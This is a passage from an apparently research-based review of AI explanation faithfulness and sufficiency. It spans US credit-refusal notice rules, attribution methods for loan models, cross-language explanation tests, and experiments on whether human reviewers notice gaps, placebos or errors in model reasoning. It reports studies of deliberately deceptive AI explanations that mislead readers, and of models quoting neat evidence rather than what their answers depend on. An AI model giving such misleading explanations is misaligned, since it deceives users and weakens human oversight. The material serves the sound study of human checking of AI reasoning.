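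The commentary also covers decisions that combine a scoring system with human judgement. If the application fails the scoring, the reasons given must come from the factors scored. If it passes but an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. A bank therefore cannot use a model's explanation as its reasons when a loan officer refused the application on other grounds.

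In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately state the principal ones. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including this circular, according to the list in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The notice also did not dispute what the documents said, according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The accuracy requirement is in the commentary, which the withdrawal left in place, so checking an inaccurate box is still a problem for the lender.

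In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule did not amend the section on refusal notices. Another rule in May removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, but this reporting is separate from what lenders must tell applicants.

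Notices are still meant to discourage deliberate discrimination, which remains illegal. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 1976 Senate report on that purpose and add an educational one, which is to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. Different tests can suit the two purposes, because a factor can contribute heavily to a refusal without being the one most worth correcting.

### How one bank's procedure chooses the reasons

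Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and the company later tried to patent. It works as follows:

1. Group related data into factors that the bank can name in a notice, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the refused applicant's, recording how much each switch changes the model's score for default risk.
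4. Average each factor's effect over every possible order of switching. This average is its *B-Shap* contribution, and the contributions add up to the whole difference between the two scores.
5. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The procedure does not test faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it ranks notices in the same order as one particular faithfulness test. That test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference profile's values and measures how much the risk falls. A notice's score is the correlation, across groups, between the fall in risk and the share of the notice's named factors that are in the group. Shanklin and colleagues then examine which reference profile to use and how to treat factors that interact.

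The law gives some support for a reference close to the approval threshold but does not require one. A notice explains why the bank refused this applicant instead of approving them, and one method in the commentary compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The commentary's other example uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Compared with that profile, an applicant could appear to fall short on a factor where many approved applicants do no better.

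The law is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments independently raise the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries independently raise them by 2.5. B-Shap assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, because each is the later of the two to switch in half of the orders.

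| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. If the applicant needed a fall of 3.5 to be approved, correcting either one alone would not be enough, but correcting the credit-use figure would. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

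Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would miss redundant factors. If either a short history or high credit use were enough to add the full 4, correcting just one would change nothing, so both would score 0, whereas B-Shap would still assign 2 to each. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement. They argue that the bank would have to justify treating the largest shares of the score difference as the "principal reasons" and explain how the resulting notice helps applicants find important errors.

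The commentary does not settle this. Both of its example methods start from the applicant's score on each factor, which is easy to get from a traditional scorecard because it awards points for each factor separately. But in a model where the effect of one factor depends on another, there may be no single score for either.

### Accurate reasons need not justify the refusal

The notice rule covers only what the lender relied on, so the principal reasons need not be enough to justify a refusal. A lender can write "length of residence" without stating whether the residence was too short, and it can leave out facts in the applicant's favour. So Explanation B could be a good notice if debt and employment were the principal reasons, even though it omits the ten years of punctual payments.

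The notice does not have to pass a strict test of behavioural sufficiency either. The word "principal" implies there may be lesser reasons, and the three or four largest factors may not reproduce a decision based on dozens.

Other parts of the regulation come closer to evidential sufficiency. A scoring system that uses age as a predictive factor must be statistically sound, and the lender must revalidate it often enough to ensure it still predicts risk. This tests whether the system's scores match how borrowers behave, which is better evidence for a refusal than the names of four factors. But the test applies to the system as a whole, and a model can predict default well on average while still penalizing two late payments too heavily for someone with this applicant's record.

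Requiring every notice to justify the refusal would help applicants judge whether to accept it. The bank would have to give the estimated risk, the level of risk at which it refuses loans and the reasons for that level, and show that it had weighed the favourable facts. A short notice can serve the more limited purpose of telling applicants which records to check, and it can be accurate without justifying the refusal.

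### When an explanation is in another language

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also lead an auditor to opposite conclusions in experiments with real models. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model receives text in one language and explains its answer in another. A company may want this if, for example, its customers write in Hindi but the staff who check the system read English.

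They used two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and translated three English test collections into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts and detecting hate speech. For each text, the model gave an answer, quoted the words it used as evidence, and wrote an explanation in either the text's language or English. The quotations stayed in the text's language in both conditions, so the researchers could mask the quoted words or remove everything else.

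Their two scores are percentages of answers. Necessity is the percentage that change when the quoted evidence is masked, and sufficiency is the percentage that stay the same when the model is given only the quoted evidence. A higher sufficiency score is therefore better, whereas in ERASER a lower one is better. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with Hindi text.

| Task | Explanation in | Necessity | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
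|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations | Hindi | 71.9% | 25.3% | 81.1% |
| Sentence relations | English | 46.1% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Fact-checking | Hindi | 57.9% | 33.4% | 74.1% |
| Fact-checking | English | 10.1% | 61.2% | 73.5% |
| Hate speech | Hindi | 61.6% | 31.2% | 69.1% |
| Hate speech | English | 56.7% | 36.1% | 68.7% |

Across all 24 combinations of task, language and model, asking for an English explanation lowered necessity and raised sufficiency, while accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. The fall in necessity was statistically significant in 19 of the 24. An auditor who used only one of these two measures would judge English explanations better or worse depending on which one they chose.

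In one example, the model had to judge whether "it was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house" supports the claim that she used an umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed its answer, but its English explanation quoted only the rain, which could be masked without changing the answer. Shorter quotations might explain some of the fall in necessity, but they would normally reduce sufficiency too, which instead rose.

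Banerjee and colleagues interpret high sufficiency combined with low necessity as a sign that the model chooses evidence that makes a neat justification instead of the evidence its answer depends on. That is plausible, but quoting one of two redundant clues would produce the same result.

The two scores may also be less independent than they appear. In most conditions they add up to between 85% and 100%. This could happen if the models tend to give a default answer, such as "not enough information", whenever much of the text is missing. Answers that were already the default would stay the same in both tests, and other answers would change in both. The consistent fall in necessity and rise in sufficiency might therefore partly reflect the same effect.

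English explanations also quoted evidence that was often closer to what people chose for sentence relations and fact-checking, but not reliably for hate speech. In one Chinese example, the English explanation left out the slur that the answer depended on and quoted more general hostility. Banerjee and colleagues recommend testing explanations in the language of the input and reporting both scores, which would at least make the conflict visible.

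### Which test to use

A developer investigating a model's mistake should usually start with necessity. Suppose the refusal at the start of this section was wrong. Explanation B points to the debt and the job, and removing them lowers the probability of refusal to 0.20. Changing only how the model treats late payments might leave that probability at about 0.80. The developer should also remove facts in groups to catch redundant causes. Infidelity is more useful for checking whether the explanation gets the size of each effect right.

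Someone contesting a decision needs to know whether correcting a particular fact would change the decision. The best comparison replaces the disputed entry with the correct value, not a blank, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Only an approval counts as a favourable response, because a large fall in the probability of refusal doesn't help the applicant if the bank still refuses. The applicant also needs to see the entries to dispute them. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, an amended Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. An applicant could then find a wrong credit-use figure even if the refusal notice did not mention it.

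A loan officer deciding whether to accept the model's advice needs to judge evidential sufficiency, which none of these scores measures. The keep-only test is still useful as a warning. Explanation B reproduces the refusal only half the time, so the officer should ask what else the model used. The officer must also consider the punctual payments, which neither explanation mentions. In the earlier calculation, those payments lowered the risk of default to 20%. A bank that refuses loans when this risk is above one in seven could still accept the advice to refuse, but should not accept a claim that the applicant will default.

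## Whether people notice that the reasons fall short

Suppose a loan officer accepts the model's advice to refuse a loan, although the model's three reasons do not justify a refusal. The officer may have missed this, or noticed it and agreed anyway. An officer can also be wrong about which reason the model relied on, and then look for the mistake in the wrong place.

Few experiments separate these failures. Many measure only whether people accept wrong answers, which is a different matter from whether they can judge support.

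### Placebo explanations

One way to test whether people weigh reasons is to give them a reason that adds no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and ask to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an uninformative placebo ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

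| | No reason | Placebo reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| **Large favour** | 24% | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. People may therefore accept an empty reason mainly when agreeing takes little effort. However, the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. The advantage of a real reason for large favours was also not statistically significant.

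The paper has more than 1,500 citations, many of them unsceptical, according to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). In Valerie Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), compliance varied with the kind of reason the experimenter gave, so people must have paid some attention to the reason.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with software. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received placebos, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

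People who read placebo explanations trusted the app about as much as those who read real ones, and generally more than those who read none. Nobody in the group given no explanation chose the salad, while four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference. The placebo text also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded people more than the word "because" did.

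Later results conflict. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people who received weak explanations in an image-classification experiment significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer followed the AI's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation. But *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one experiment in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only if people believed the explanation came from a human. People are presumably less willing to follow a system when they can see that its explanation is poor.

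An explanation can also draw attention away from what it explains. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they judged shift plans recommended by an AI system. When the screen included an explanation, people spent more time looking at it and less looking at the plan, although they did not accept significantly more plans or feel significantly more confident. The paper suggests that reading the explanation replaced checking the plan. That is plausible, but any extra text on a screen draws some attention, and a shorter look at the plan is not necessarily a worse check.

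### Explanations written for another case

A placebo explanation from a language model can be much harder to spot than "because I have to make copies". In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) made placebos by swapping explanations between cases, so each one was fluent and detailed but described a different case.

Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, a judge saw the forecast, the data behind it, how much each input had influenced it and the forecasting program's overall accuracy. The judge then estimated how far off the forecast was by choosing one of four ranges, and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Because the judges were language models, the results suggest how human readers might behave but are not evidence that they behave this way.

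| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly affected accuracy. Confidence rose with the real explanations (p = 0.002) and, at borderline significance, with the placebos (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content.

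The evidence for this is weak. The increases are at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Confidence did not differ significantly between real and placebo explanations, though a larger test might have found a significant difference. In another experiment by the same researchers, with the same task and supporting data, adding real explanations did not significantly raise confidence (p = 0.62).

A further experiment found a larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues fed the program false readings for earlier weeks, which made its forecasts unreliable, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they had no explanations, but only 15% when they had them. They correctly called 95.0% of ordinary forecasts reliable when they had no explanations, and 98.3% when they had them. The explanations may simply have made the judges more likely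 to answer "reliable".

The explanations that reassured the judges accurately described how the program had used the false readings. The experiments measured the judges' reliance and confidence, but nobody asked them whether the explanations gave enough support for the forecasts.

### Missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to testing whether people notice missing support. They showed each of 800 US workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk one case: a picture and short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each person was asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

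The researchers started with reasoning that they had checked for errors. They left some of it clean and altered the rest in one of three ways:

- An *omission* removed a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- A *contradiction* rewrote a step so that it conflicted with the others.
- A *hallucination* added a detail that was not in the picture or the description.

In the loan example, an omission might be removing the sentence that says debt repayments already take half the applicant's income. The explanation would still read smoothly, but it would no longer give a figure to support "high debt".

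| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Three in five people missed the omission. People reported errors at a rate of 15.5% even when the reasoning was clean, so a fairer measure of detection is the increase over that rate. The increase was 24 percentage points for omissions, compared with 54 for contradictions and 51 for hallucinations. Vision-language models given the same task also found omissions hardest to detect. Contradictions and invented details appear on the page, but readers can notice an omission only by working out what the argument needs.

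Some people may have noticed the gap and still answered no, because a missing step is not obviously a "factual or logical error". Readers could also see the picture, so they may have filled in the step themselves, as people do when an everyday argument leaves out the obvious. Park and colleagues acknowledge this. Such a reader might be right that the verdict had enough support, even though the reasoning would fail Chu and colleagues' strict closure test. The researchers checked that a step was missing, but they did not measure how strongly the remaining steps supported the verdict.

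The results also differed between right and wrong verdicts, which the averages don't show. Half the verdicts matched the scenario's label in an existing collection of moral judgements, and the other half contradicted it.

| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matches the label** | Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| **Matches the label** | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
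| **Contradicts the label** | Clean | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| **Contradicts the label** | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |

On average, omissions left agreement and trust largely unchanged, as Park and colleagues conclude. But when the verdict matched the label, an omission lowered both by about 0.7 points. When the verdict contradicted the label, few people agreed with it in the first place, and the omission made little difference.

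People also reported errors in clean reasoning much more often when it led to an unpopular verdict (27%, compared with 4%). Some may have treated their disagreement as proof of an error. Others may have been right, because reasoning with no missing steps can still be too weak to justify a verdict that most people reject. Readers seem to be least critical of reasons for conclusions they already accept. A loan officer who expected to refuse an applicant would probably overlook more gaps in the reasons for refusal than one who expected to approve the loan.

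Omissions may be common in practice. They were the most frequent error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning written by six models. However, a model labelled the errors, and in a separate check with the same instructions, it reported errors in 20% of reasoning that had none, so the true number of omissions is probably lower.

### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in another. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged cases, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

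These percentages appear to include the clean reasoning, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real errors. But the effect of tone was greatest for omissions. If a model rewrites its loan advice in a more confident tone and keeps the same three reasons, the reasons fall further short of justifying the advice, and fewer readers are likely to object.

### Noticing a gap and still agreeing

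People who noticed a flaw in the reasoning mostly stopped trusting the system. Park and colleagues found that people who read flawed reasoning and reported an error gave average ratings of 1.99 for trust and 3.30 for agreement. Those who missed the error gave average ratings of 3.12 and 4.08, close to the ratings for clean reasoning.

An average of 3.30 is not far below the midpoint of the scale, so some of the people who reported an error probably still agreed with the verdict. Park and colleagues do not report how many. It is also unclear whether noticing an error led people to reject the verdict, or whether people who already rejected it were more likely to look for an error.

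The researchers counted how often people missed an error and still gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. This happened in 27.5% of omission cases, 14.5% of contradiction cases and 13.0% of hallucination cases. An appendix gives different figures for the same measure, including 42% for omissions when the verdict was correct and 35% when it was incorrect. In both sets of figures, omissions were by far the most likely error for people to miss while still agreeing with or trusting the model.

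A loan officer who notices a gap in the model's reasons can sometimes reasonably agree with its conclusion, because the officer may have other grounds for refusing the loan. The mistake would be to accept the model's reasons as if they justified the refusal. To detect this, researchers would need to ask separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the stated reasons are enough to justify it. Asking about "errors" in the reasoning only partly covers the second question.

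The interviews in Eiband and colleagues' small study suggest that people can make this distinction without prompting. Three of the ten people who read placebos said the information was not enough to justify ignoring the mother's dislike of salad. In the group with real explanations, five people accepted the app's reason as true and relevant but found it insufficient. They chose another meal, even though the app's certainty about the salad was high, because they thought the salad's advantage over the alternatives was too small.

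### Invalid reasons for false claims

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are less easily misled when a false explanation is also illogical. In the study, 1,192 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and people could revise their ratings. About half the labels were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only the labels, while others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

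A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though not necessarily because they were better arguments. Someone who already leans towards the right answer has more room to move away from it than towards it.

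The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. In one example, the headline was that the broadcaster Newsmax planned to expand to capitalise on support for Donald Trump. The explanation supporting it was that Newsmax had been a vocal supporter of Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

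When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid (a regression coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.02). One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase in belief, but the coefficient and the section's heading both indicate a decrease. This result is some of the best evidence that readers respond to whether reasons support a conclusion, not only to whether an explanation is present.

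The result did not extend to true headlines that the AI called false. If people had noticed that the explanations were invalid, they would have believed those headlines more. The estimated effect was instead a decrease in belief, though it was not significant (−0.31, p = 0.13).

Danry and colleagues also wrote only one deceptive explanation for each of the 28 headlines, either valid or invalid, so the invalid ones may have happened to accompany less believable headlines. Validity is also a stricter standard than sufficiency, because reasons can be enough to justify a conclusion without guaranteeing it. An experiment on sufficiency would keep the headline the same and vary how strongly the explanation supports it.

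### Checking a model that is usually right

Researchers in *scalable oversight* study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people checked a model's answers to hard questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right 75% of the time.

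In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The odds they gave the model's answer rose even when it was wrong, by a factor of 2.2 on average, compared with 4.5 when it was right.

The model had answered one of each person's four questions wrongly in advance, which gave 192 chances to catch a mistake. People answered correctly in 72 cases. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, questioning the model helped people overcome its mistake because they drew out contradictory statements, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions works on an inconsistent model, but a model can give the same inadequate reasons every time.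 Reading arguments for both answers beforehand seemed to help when the model was wrong, though it did not improve accuracy overall.

The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that such answers were usually but not always right. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but these did not significantly improve their accuracy.

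After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second group, who earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever people confirmed one of the claims in an answer, they became more confident in its conclusion. If so, part of the mistake was treating correct claims as enough to justify the conclusion. An answer to a legal question can state three rules correctly without showing that they settle the case, so confirming all three should not convince a careful reader.

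However, the study did not isolate this cause. The questions were difficult, and the sources people found online may have misled them regardless of what the model wrote. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as everyone else. A proper comparison would need many more such people and would need to examine the questions the model got wrong.

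The study also measures reliance on wrong answers rather than whether people can judge support. In one Lojban question, the model had to choose between two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. It reasoned that one verb meant "cry" and the other meant "scream". If those definitions were right, its reasons were enough to settle the choice, so a reader needed to look up the words rather than weigh the argument, which tests what Johnson and Blair call acceptability.

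### Mistaking which reason mattered

Readers may correctly judge that a model's steps support its answer and still be wrong about which steps it used. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning traces from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school mathematics problems.

Researchers first tested which sentences in a model's reasoning trace influenced later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence, with randomness turned off. If the new version had a clearly different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, they saw a trace with one sentence marked and had to choose which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint,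 they were also shown how the marked sentence changed when the correct choice was deleted.

Participants scored 29.0% on average, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. People who took longer, had a scientific background or had more experience of AI did no better. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions.

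One example suggests why the task was so hard. The problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres. But the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have started planning its next step instead of stating the distance.

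A reader who chose the restated problem would have picked the sentence that best supports the marked one. But deleting the restated problem changed nothing, presumably because the model could still get the distance from the original question. The same redundancy can give a loan reason a necessity score of 0. People scored only 20.9% on the questions from Qwen3-32B's traces, which is worse than guessing. They may have been choosing sentences that supported the marked one but that the model didn't need. They scored 37.8% on the questions from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

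The test therefore measures whether people can predict a model's behaviour from its trace, and it does not show that they misjudge how well the steps support the answer. It also covers only how one sentence influences another, not how it influences the final answer. For example, deleting "let me break this down" might change what the model writes next without changing its total for James's week.

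For a loan officer, the result is mainly a warning about diagnosing the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly refuses an applicant and its trace discusses the applicant's late payments at length, the officer may assume the late payments caused the refusal. Someone would have to change the late payments and run the model again to find out.

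## What helps reviewers check the support

Reviewers can miss a gap in a model's reasons, so researchers have tried changing what reviewers see and when. In the PhD thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) defines an explanation's *utility* as whether it helps the reader reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision. Most experiments on utility measure whether people reject wrong answers or find wrong steps, not whether they can judge if the reasons justify the conclusion.

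### Evidence, sources and explanations

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people each review a model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One group read an explanation of each verdict and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. A control group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

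People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Neither verdict explanations nor uncertainty explanations made a significant difference. People used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts with verdict explanations, 32.1% with uncertainty explanations and 35.5% with neither.

People reported using the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, more often than any other information. But explanations seem to have replaced some of their reading. In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had explanations. A reader who skips a document cannot find out what the explanation left out, though skipping it does little harm if the explanation summarises it fairly.

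The uncertainty explanations were sometimes confusing. One concerned the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A document denied that a professor had said this, and the explanation cited the denial as evidence against the claim, but cited the words "never generate", from the same sentence, as evidence for it.

The study, which Sun reprints in the thesis, cannot show how much the evidence helped, because every participant had it. A version with a no-evidence group would be more informative. The study also measures reliance more than the ability to judge a claim. In a pilot, volunteers who had to decide whether claims were true often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

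Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did include such a comparison, using links to sources, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last two columns show how well people thought the response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

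| Shown with the answer | People's accuracy, AI right | People's accuracy, AI wrong | Minutes per question, AI wrong | Justification rating, AI right | Justification rating, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 | 5.99 | 5.44 |

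Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically. Some of those ratings may have been reasonable, since false statements can support a wrong answer well if the reader has no way to check them. Sources made people more accurate both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but added about half a minute to the time people spent on questions it got wrong.

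The best display depends on how often the model is right. If people's behaviour stayed the same, showing sources alone would give the highest accuracy only when the model was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, showing sources with an explanation would give higher accuracy overall, although people would accept more of the model's mistakes.

People clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, though this may be because more careful people clicked more. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people who thought aloud as they worked with ChatGPT had a click rate of 63.8%. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, and all but three of their participants opened at least one.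 Easier access probably helped, though the two tasks differed in other ways.

Contradictions in an explanation can also make readers doubt the answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the answers to those three questions may just have been easier to doubt.

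### Ways of laying out the steps

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive displays of the same solutions to school mathematics problems. The displays put the problem and a summary beside the reasoning, gave each variable its own colour and let readers move through the steps. Each of 125 university students used one format to check ten solutions.

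| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three displays significantly improved both kinds of accuracy compared with ordinary text, but none was significantly faster. The paper reports the same test statistic and p-value for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a mistake, so the separate comparisons with ordinary text are more reliable.

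Nine of the ten solutions each student checked contained an error, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The share of students who found the wrong step is stronger evidence that the displays helped, because students couldn't find it just by assuming every solution was wrong. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment barely tests how often students call a correct solution wrong.

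Students were most satisfied with the diagram, but they most wanted to use the interactive text for studying mathematics.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested false alarms more directly. Fifty people saw GPT-5 solutions, some with a planted error, in six formats. The last column shows which format people preferred overall.

| Format | False alarms on correct solutions | Found the planted error | Preferred overall |
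|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan followed by solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Ordered subproblems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Reusable template | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did much worse than plain reasoning on both measures. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them check. The plan format supports this conclusion, but the subproblem format is weaker evidence for it, because people most often named that format as the best for locating errors and did locate 90.5% of the errors in it.

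The false-alarm rates are also imprecise. Each person judged each format once in this part of the study, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% could come from as few as two false alarms against five. The formats also did not all have errors on the same problems, because the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats for questions that required combining facts from several passages.

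In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) designed reasoning traces for the person checking them. Each step lists its goal, premises and result, so a reader can check it without remembering the rest. Clicking on a reference highlights the earlier steps that the current step relies on. Eighty people used either these traces or ordinary ones to check four answers to school mathematics problems. Two of the answers were wrong.

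| | User-centred traces | Ordinary traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers corrected after feedback | 36% | 60% |

People found the user-centred traces significantly easier and more useful than the ordinary ones. Their average performance with them was lower on both measures, but not significantly. The correction rates leave out people who never recognised a wrong answer. Only 13 of the 37 people with user-centred traces recognised at least one, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces. This difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest a benefit that the correction rates missed.

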